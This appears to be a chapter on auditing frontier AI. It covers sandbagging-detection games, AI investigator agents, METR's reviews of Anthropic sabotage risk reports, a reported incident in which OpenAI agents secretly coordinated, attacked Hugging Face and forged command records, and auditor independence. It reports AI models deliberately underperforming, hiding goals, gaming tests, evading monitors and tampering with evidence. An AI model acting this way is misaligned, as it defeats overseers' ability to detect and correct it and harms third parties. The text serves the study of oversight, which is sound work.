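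After the first phase the blue team had judged only one model, Oak, correctly. It reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. Its success with Oak was also partly luck. It was most suspicious of Oak's results on a reasoning test, where the model was not holding back, and less suspicious of the hacking tasks, where Oak was deliberately underperforming.

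Training improved the result to two out of five. The investigators trained a model on one correct solution to a test question, and if its score then jumped, they suspected that it already had the ability. This exposed Cedar and largely cleared Maple. The team ran out of time to try the method on Yew or on Oak's hacking tasks, but Taylor and colleagues later found that it would probably have cleared Yew and exposed Oak. The training also sometimes raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so it is better at removing sandbagging than at proving it.

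Two correct out of five is worse than guessing, but not by enough to mean much. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time, and one or none about 19% of the time. The exercise had only one blue team, so it can't give a dependable detection rate. It does show that experienced people with 240 hours, or 48 per model, can wrongly clear one model and wrongly accuse others with great confidence.

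How hard the red team tried also affected the results. In a trial round, when it made only a token attempt to deceive, reading transcripts and prompting the models mostly worked, although one of the two sandbaggers still escaped detection. The final models were harder to catch because the red team had trained them to copy a weaker model's real mistakes. A malicious developer could do the same, but a model that learned to sandbag by accident might be easier to catch, for instance if its written reasoning revealed it. That kind of detection may be getting harder. OpenAI reports that when it pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag without being detected.

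### AI investigators

A person who has played one of these games knows the answer and can't play it again, and few people are skilled enough to play. Researchers have therefore built AI investigators, which are language models that question another model, use auditing tools and report suspected problems. Researchers can restart them from the same point hundreds of times.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that in 2025 an auditing agent working alone found the hidden-goal model's goal in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fix on an early idea and to lose track of long investigations. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%, still below the human teams' rate of three in four. Ten independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success about 75% of the time, but a person or program would still have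 to recognise the right answer among the ten.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested an AI agent as an investigator on a much wider range of faults. They trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. In each investigation, the agent wrote 25,000 tokens, roughly 19,000 words, and then submitted ten guesses. The researchers ran 16 investigations of each model with each of 13 sets of tools, more than 11,000 in all, which would take a human team years.

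The investigator identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had a second model write a varied batch of openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools for examining the model's internals helped on some of the easier targets, but none beat the best tools that worked from outside. That seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were the key to success in the hidden-goal game. One likely reason is that the newer investigators had no training data to search.

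How the researchers hid the behaviour affected success more than most of the tools did. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. An auditor who had tried her tools only on the easiest group would have been far too confident in them.

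The agents easily found behaviour that shows up in ordinary replies, such as flattery. They did worse when they had to form the right idea from a clue. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The agent's tools pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and never looked for the cheating. Another model grew steadily more excitable during a conversation. The agents had summaries that described this directly, but they mistook it for an attempt to please the user.

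False alarms are the largest hidden problem. An investigation counted as a success if any one of its ten guesses was right, so even a successful run could contain nine wrong guesses. One tool that nudged models towards honesty led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and investigators using it succeeded only 22.3% of the time. Anthropic's separate red-teaming agent, which holds hundreds of conversations at once, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts for people to read. If such an agent produced 500 transcripts and each took ten minutes to read, a reviewer would spend more than 80 hours on them.

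People are still needed to confirm what an AI investigator reports, which takes more than reproducing the behaviour. The open model that Sheshadri and colleagues used had quirks before they trained it, so an investigator could report a real quirk and still get no credit. In an actual audit, a person has to decide whether such a quirk is a fault, whether the developer intended it, and whether it could hurt anyone. Anthropic has automated one part of confirmation with an agent that turns a described behaviour into a test. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it.

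These figures probably understate what AI investigators can do now. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Anthropic's results date from July 2025. OpenAI tests its models on 41 real faults from its own research, including some cases of misbehaving models that the AI must rediscover without a hint. GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5%, and OpenAI reports 78% for GPT-6 Astra. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a new way to bring out hidden behaviour with a little extra training, without knowing what triggers it, though nobody has yet compared it with the alternatives.

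### Skill, time and severity

The result of a search depends on who does it and for how long. UK AISI's experts spent six hours on GPT-5.5, but that is weak evidence of how long a typical criminal would need, and a less experienced team might have reported after the same time that the safeguards held. In the sandbagging game, the blue team might have got two of its wrong answers right with a few more days. Readers can allow for this when a report gives the team's experience and hours, but nobody has a reliable formula for converting experience into hours.

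Severity ratings also vary because they combine judgements about how much harm an attack could do, how many people could carry it out, and how hard it is to fix. Two testers may agree that a jailbreak works on 6 of 20 prohibited requests but disagree about whether to call it universal. Even in computer security, which has a standard severity scale, Julia Wunder and colleagues found in 2023 that 68% of 59 people who rated the same flaws a second time gave at least some of them a different severity. Comparable figures for AI red teaming are hard to find, but an auditor can measure how much her testers' ratings differ by having two of them rate each finding separately.

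### When a search finds nothing

The value of an empty search depends on how often the team would have found a fault that was there. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that her team never accuses an innocent model. If the team finds hidden goals 75% of the time, as the human teams did, the chance that the model still has one after a clean search is

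(0.30 × 0.25) / (0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70) ≈ 10%

If the team finds them only 22% of the time, the rate for AI investigators on the hardest models, the answer is about 25%. The second search would cost just as much but barely change her mind. She can't know which figure applies, because both come from models that researchers deliberately altered, and a goal that arose in ordinary training might be easier or harder to find.

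False alarms also weaken the evidence from an audit. The sandbagging team's first report flagged one of the two models that were sandbagging and all three that weren't, so a flag from that team was no reason to suspect a model.

Two teams working separately can show roughly how many faults both have missed. Suppose one finds 10 faults, the other finds 8, and 4 of these are the same. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, or 40%, so its 8 faults are perhaps 40% of a total of 20. Together the teams have found 14, which leaves about 6. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking and releasing some animals and then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The estimate is usually too low, because both teams tend to find the easy faults first and because it leaves out faults that neither team could find.

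## How experts judge the developer's own evidence

Even weeks of adversarial testing may not show an auditor whether a developer is right to call its model safe. That also depends on how the company trained the model, how closely it monitors the model in use, and what the model could do before anyone intervened. In some audits, therefore, outside experts run few or no new tests. They read the company's risk report and the non-public material behind it, question its staff, and say how far they agree with the report's conclusions.

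METR has reviewed Anthropic's own evidence several times. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. The report defined sabotage as a model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

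Anthropic based its argument on the claims that the models made too many mistakes on long, complex tasks to carry out an elaborate plan, couldn't reliably hide their reasoning during such tasks, and were unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. It applied these claims to nine routes to disaster, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors.

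### Questions, answers and redactions

On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team the draft report, including the passages it planned to redact. It also shared an internal review by another Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence it had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. METR could also talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

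METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions its judgement would depend on. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that training had not penalised the model for writing down thoughts about deception. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption, and why. METR asked that employees be able to read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. The answers are confidential.

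Anthropic's second claim relied on reading what the model wrote, but a model penalised in training for writing about a bad plan may learn to stop writing about it without giving up the plan. Anthropic first said that this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the risk report. Testing the finished model would probably not have revealed this. METR learned of it only because Anthropic investigated its own records and passed on a result that weakened its case.

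To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one employee and found no substantial inconsistency. If one in five of the relevant employees had known something that contradicted the checklist, one interview would have had a 20% chance of reaching such a person, and ten interviews an 89% chance.

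METR couldn't check some of the answers, including Anthropic's estimate of how much more "effective compute" had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. This measure combines extra computing power with better training methods. The estimate helped to rule out a sudden leap in ability. Anthropic explained its calculation, but METR had no direct way to verify the figures.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how extensive they were, whether the company's stated reasons were sound, whether they fairly balanced commercial secrecy and openness, and whether any of them bore on a point METR disputed. It found the 2025 redactions reasonable but recommended that Anthropic summarise the hidden material on how the models differed in ability, which Anthropic did in the published version.

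METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, examined five redactions. Anthropic had withheld four of the passages as intellectual property, but METR noted that one of the four contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little harm. Only someone who has seen the redacted text can make these checks. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have included in the report the facts it had sent privately, so a company can still keep information from the public by leaving it out of the report.

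### Where METR disagreed

METR judged each claim in the 2025 report on whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. It called an issue minor if it was very unlikely to change the main conclusion, significant if it added real uncertainty to a claim, and critical if it would probably change the main conclusion. An early version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had improved the report.

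The most important dispute was over whether a model must think in writing to conceal a bad goal. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 would have needed a strategy to hide its motives everywhere, and would have had to devise it without any written reasoning. METR replied that a model might have picked up the habit of not mentioning a goal, perhaps during training. Recognising a test might be just as automatic, in which case Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour were weaker evidence than the company thought.

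METR also doubted how much the hidden-goal exercise proved. Anthropic had cited it as evidence that its investigators could find a misaligned model. METR said the planted behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding them was little evidence that investigators would find subtler faults. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, mainly because Opus 4 had limited abilities and METR had experience with earlier models.

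METR's agreement with the next report was more qualified. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about Opus 4.6, and the answers eased some of METR's concerns and raised others. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for anything that might reward a model for seeking power. The scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but Anthropic told METR that people had looked at those tasks and found them no more worrying than the rest. METR then downgraded its objection. Anthropic also disclosed problems with an experiment on covert sabotage, which meant that the model was probably worse at sabotage than the company had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's skill but slightly more worried that other experiments contained unnoticed errors.

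METR had two main objections to the Opus 4.6 report. The model might have recognised that its behaviour was being tested, and Anthropic's assessment had missed some of its misbehaviour. Anthropic had also relied mainly on a small staff survey to argue that the model's abilities were limited. METR marked itself "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment. It still agreed that the overall risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer working before release wouldn't have that evidence.

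The survey became the central problem in May 2026, when METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's case depended heavily on non-public evidence, including the survey. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. It objected to the survey's sample of 16 employees, its coarse questions and their framing. It added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

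Even if all 16 employees had given the same answer, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of all staff who would answer differently would reach about 19%. A larger survey would narrow that range but would still collect impressions, which can be mistaken. METR had already found programmers who believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### How fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

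In its next and much deeper review, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's data on training and computing power, results for unreleased models and the company's own analyses, and interviewed its researchers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the findings METR published on 5 November, including its judgement that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

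| Evidence or judgement | Figure | How much weight it bears |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | The main published measurement, though it covers tasks that are easy to check |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times | Very weak, according to METR |
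| Share of the speed-up caused by AI | About 80% | A very uncertain estimate |
| METR's overall judgement of the speed-up | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 | Disputed to some extent within the team |

The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in its Haiku 5.5 system card. METR's figure is higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these, which finished training between July and October. An auditor who could see only public models would have had a weaker case that progress had sped up.

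METR was confident that the speed-up didn't come from faster growth in computing power for training, but it was much less sure how much of the speed-up was due to AI. It gave the staff polls little weight because employees put little effort into answering them, and because a person who works faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The estimate of 12 times was also double what staff had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

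The estimated speed-up also depends on the baseline. If the index had risen by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 a year since, the speed-up would be 1.9 times. METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a more typical rate were 13 points a year, the same recent progress would be a speed-up of about 1.5 times. But METR also thought it might be underestimating the pace if AI takes over more research tasks and progress speeds up further.

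METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company's position at the time was that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. After reading the public and private versions and other internal data, METR said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

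The two "twice as fast" figures measure different things, however. Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared it with the company's own past. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI would be making it about 1.7 times as fast (2 / 1.2). On that reading, METR's central figures for October are consistent with Anthropic's statement that the factor was below two. METR objected to the overall impression the August report gave, and readers can't fully check that objection because Anthropic redacted so much.

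Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the November assessment, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

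Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, since METR's own concern was that AI was advancing too quickly. But the redactions make it hardest for readers to judge the conclusion METR was least confident in, that no bottleneck would stop further progress over the next 12 months. METR changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detail.

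Two things make the main finding more credible despite the redactions. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The blogger thezvi also reports, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that the METR team hadn't expected to find a substantial speed-up, so it was not just confirming what it already believed. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In a 10 November filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met that threshold, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

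### Three investigators at OpenAI

Experts can also judge evidence about something that has already gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research went to OpenAI to find out what the agents had done and why. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

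Three of the seven agreed questions were basic ones about which models took part, what instructions they had and whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour. The other four were about the order of events, how the agents had collaborated, how they had reasoned and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. The investigation didn't cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems or the company's planned fixes, so the investigators couldn't say whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

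OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions about the data, for six days in total. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit OpenAI added a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

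The investigators tested whether these records were complete by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcripts of the agents that had sent them. They estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. This was a useful check on OpenAI's selection, but OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts. The agents had also interfered with the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, they had made it look as if they had run a different command. The cases the investigators found were small and easy to spot, but a more ambitious forgery might have left no trace.

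People couldn't have read all this material. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, reading them at 250 words a minute would take 65 years of full-time work. The investigators instead gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using around $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. One of these agents left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, they didn't make clear that a change submitted to Hugging Face's code with stolen credentials was malicious.

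The investigators used work by GPT-5.6 Sol, although about 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of that model. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They spot-checked its work by hand but often had to accept its account.

Nearly all the other agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI had since shut down, so the investigators couldn't query it. They could read its reasoning from the attack, but they couldn't change its instructions or give it only solvable tasks to see whether it still cheated. Without such experiments, any explanation of why it attacked relies on interpreting its transcripts.

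OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published account. It limited quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. According to a statement at the front, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where noted. METR also admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. Readers can allow for that influence, but can't tell which sentences it affected.

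### Reviewing a test instead of repeating it

Some of a developer's evidence comes from experiments that outsiders can't afford to repeat. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download and retrain. Refusals offer little protection in such a model, because a criminal can train them away. OpenAI therefore tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could by fine-tuning it on biology tasks and hacking challenges. It then compared the result with o3, which was not available for download. The retrained model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its high-risk threshold.

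That comparison is reassuring only if OpenAI trained the model about as well as a capable attacker would. If it had stopped too early or chosen the wrong training tasks, the model would have looked safer than it was. METR and other outside experts carried out a methodology review, in which they examined OpenAI's plans and early results and recommended improvements instead of repeating the training. OpenAI explained that few organisations outside the largest developers have the equipment and skills for experiments on this scale, and said the advice had changed how it did the fine-tuning. METR's *Updates* lists a summary from October 2025 of what METR recommended and how OpenAI followed up.

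A methodology review takes little effort and can improve an experiment while there is still time to change it. An expert who has fine-tuned many models can see that a training run was too short, but she can't know what a longer run would have produced or whether the developer left out an unfavourable run. Publishing the recommendations that the developer rejected, along with its reasons for rejecting them, lets other experts judge whether they mattered. If anyone can download the model, those experts can also eventually do the fine-tuning themselves, which makes this kind of review easier to check than a verdict on a private model.

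### Experts who grade companies

Some experts judge several companies at once for a scorecard. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff gathered evidence on 35 indicators for eight companies, using public documents and answers from companies that filled in a questionnaire. The indicators covered six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, and plans for preventing a catastrophe. Eight outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in each area, and the institute averaged the grades.

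Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ overall and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five companies (xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba) got a D or D−. No company scored above a D on preventing catastrophe.

The index gives average grades without a measure of how much the experts agreed. An average of C could come from eight experts who all gave a C, or from four who gave an A and four who gave an F. In the second case, a different panel could produce a very different ranking.

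Adding experts makes the average grade steadier but doesn't correct mistakes in the evidence they share. If individual grades typically differ by 0.6 of a grade point, the average of eight has a standard error of about 0.2. But if a company's questionnaire answers describe a safety team that exists only on paper, all eight experts may give it too much credit. A company that publishes little may score badly because it does little safety work or because it doesn't disclose what it does, and experts can't tell which from documents alone. This gives companies a reason to publish more, which is useful in itself, though it may mainly reward those that write well.

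In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues rated the documents in which 12 companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, covering how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52%, so the low scores partly reflect weaknesses common to all 12 companies.

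Scoring a company on 65 specific criteria leaves less room for general impressions than giving it six broad grades. An assessor can check whether a framework gives a number for how much risk the company will accept, and most frameworks didn't. If a second assessor scored a random 100 of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the results would give a reasonable measure of agreement. The percentages still depend on how much weight each criterion gets, and they describe what a company has written down, so a company could score well while ignoring its own framework.

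### Would a reviewer notice a misleading report?

Reviewers are good at finding places where the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. METR needed no secret data to object in May that a survey of 16 people was a weak basis for a claim about how fast research was moving. That objection looked stronger in November, when METR found that AI was already speeding up the work considerably. A test can't find such gaps, because a score doesn't show whether the conclusion drawn from it is right.

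Missing or false evidence is harder to notice. When METR published its 2025 review, it said its practices at the time wouldn't hold up against a developer trying to game the process. The auditing games described in the previous chapter measured how often investigators found a fault planted in a model. Comparable experiments with risk reports are hard to find, so it's unclear whether a team like METR's would catch most misleading reports or only a few.

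Researchers could test how well reviewers detect a misleading risk report. A developer could prepare several versions of an old report, leaving some honest and changing a figure or removing an unfavourable experiment in others. Teams of reviewers would question staff as usual without knowing which version they had, and staff would give answers consistent with that version. The number of altered reports the reviewers caught and honest ones they wrongly accused would give a rough idea of how far to trust a favourable review. The result would probably overstate the reviewers' ability, because people playing a role might lie less skilfully than a company with billions at stake.

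An auditor can replace some of the developer's evidence with her own. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic for evidence that the systems monitoring its models were accurate, and Anthropic sent some. METR considered testing the monitors on its own collection of transcripts of misbehaviour, but dropped the idea because the transcripts didn't resemble the behaviour Anthropic was looking for. In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and, according to METR, found several new weaknesses.

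## Who pays, who may publish and what the law requires

The METR researcher who attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems could do so only because Anthropic had agreed. Outside auditors depend on the company they examine for access, often for permission to publish and sometimes for money. A company can use any of these to influence an audit, even when everyone involved is honest.

### How a company can influence its auditors

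An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy on the client. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists some less obvious ties. An assessor who used to work for a developer may still own shares she can't sell yet, and one who has never worked there may hope to work there. The paper cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

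A developer can bias an audit by choosing the auditor, even if it pays nothing. Suppose five honest auditors, each with a defensible rubric, would put the health chatbot's rate of seriously harmful answers at 0.7%, 0.9%, 1.2%, 1.5% and 2.1%. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, the developer only has to know which auditors are lenient and invite one of them.

Control over publication can have the same effect. Suppose the chatbot's true rate of harmful answers is 1.5% and each audit uses 600 questions. An audit then has about an 11% chance of finding fewer than 6 harmful answers by luck, which would appear to support the developer's claim. If the developer commissions five such audits and can block any of them, the chance that at least one looks good enough to release is 45%. The public would then see one honestly conducted audit and not hear about the other four.

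### The Gujarat trial

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and two other economists worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test what happens when companies lose this control. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and most of these plants hired and paid a private firm to do it. Auditors were supposed to visit three times a year and measure the plant's air and water pollution. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a full audit cost around 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

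The trial covered 473 plants in the state's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, and lasted two years. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. They changed four things:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
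| Checks | None | Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Extra pay for accurate reports in the second year |

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. False reporting was worst for particulate matter, the fine dust that damages the lungs. According to a summary of the trial by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, when 59% did. Many of the invented readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

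The new system cut the rate of false passes by 23 percentage points, from 29% to about 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more accurately for plants in the new one, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from better auditors. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. The Gujarat government adopted the reforms in January 2015.

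The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. They had some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. The old rules already required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years, allowed it to strike off those that cheated, and barred any firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Koivula and Tlaie recommend similar rotation for AI auditors, but rotation wasn't enough in Gujarat.

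### How far the trial applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warned in their article that the findings might not apply to other sectors. But in a later summary, they called it reasonable to assume that a suitably adapted version of the reforms would work in other audit markets. Some of the conditions that made the reforms work in Gujarat are missing in AI.

A second team can check whether an auditor told the truth about the smoke from a chimney by measuring it again, and an independent team could rescore the chatbot's 600 answers in much the same way. But nobody can measure whether a reviewer was right that the risk of sabotage is "very low", so there is no simple way to pay her for accuracy.

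Gujarat also had a regulator that acted on what it learned. In the year before the trial, almost 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off temporarily. The plants presumably cleaned up because they expected accurate reports to lead to penalties. An AI auditor who finds a serious problem mostly has to rely on publicity and the developer's willingness to fix it.

Random assignment would also be harder in AI. Many firms in Gujarat could take the same measurements, but only a handful of organisations can examine a leading AI developer, and they have different skills. Random assignment might send a team that studies deceptive models to assess the risk of biological weapons.

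The biggest difference may be what auditors stand to lose. Gujarat's auditors wanted fees. The best-known AI auditors refuse payment from developers, but they still need developers to give them access. That need influenced how METR worded parts of its report on the Hugging Face attack. Paying METR from a central pool wouldn't remove that pressure, but giving an outside body the power to decide who audits whom would.

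### Anthropic's three tiers and OpenAI's four assessors

Auditors have gained much better terms since 2023. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies.

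Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed with auditors over the details. Both companies had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its arrangements the next day, and OpenAI followed on 16 November.

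Anthropic's scheme has three tiers, and METR is the only auditor in the highest. OpenAI has a separate agreement with each of four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcements on the scope of most of these agreements.

| Arrangement | What the auditor can examine | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, tier 1 (SecureBio) | Narrow questions, currently the section on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Only with Anthropic's approval |
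| Anthropic, tier 2 | More information than tier 1 | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the auditor can dispute in public |
| Anthropic, tier 3 (METR) | Internal tools and information, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Similar to tier 2 |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems | Two reports, after redaction |
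| OpenAI, Goodfire | The inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training | Findings as the work progresses |
| OpenAI, METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date; a further test of its monitoring is under discussion | After redaction |
| OpenAI, Transluce | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | One report, after redaction, with nothing on internal-only models |

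The six METR employees at Anthropic have company computers and office space. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may otherwise share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

Contact with staff is more limited at OpenAI. Apollo's six assessors, who will be there for four months, can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The restriction on publishing protects OpenAI from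 rumours, but an employee's account of a problem may never reach the public.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its six-week pilot in unusual detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will receive the unredacted report.

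The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most restrictive of these terms. Transluce will be able to examine at least one such model. If it finds that the model deceives its users while a released model doesn't, the public will read only about the released one. The board committee will know, but although it oversees OpenAI on the public's behalf, it has no duty to pass on what it learns.

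### The companies' reasons and the critics' objections

Both companies argue that they can't publish everything. Anthropic wants to protect its trade secrets and keep some of its safety information from malicious users, so it shows the evidence to a few outsiders, who tell the public what they conclude. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies, although it tries to share such details when the need is great enough. METR's team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to material that only a small group inside METR can see.

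Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks to spot risks before they hurt the public, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't send them away. Anthropic chose METR and agreed to the terms voluntarily, so it could presumably let the arrangement lapse.

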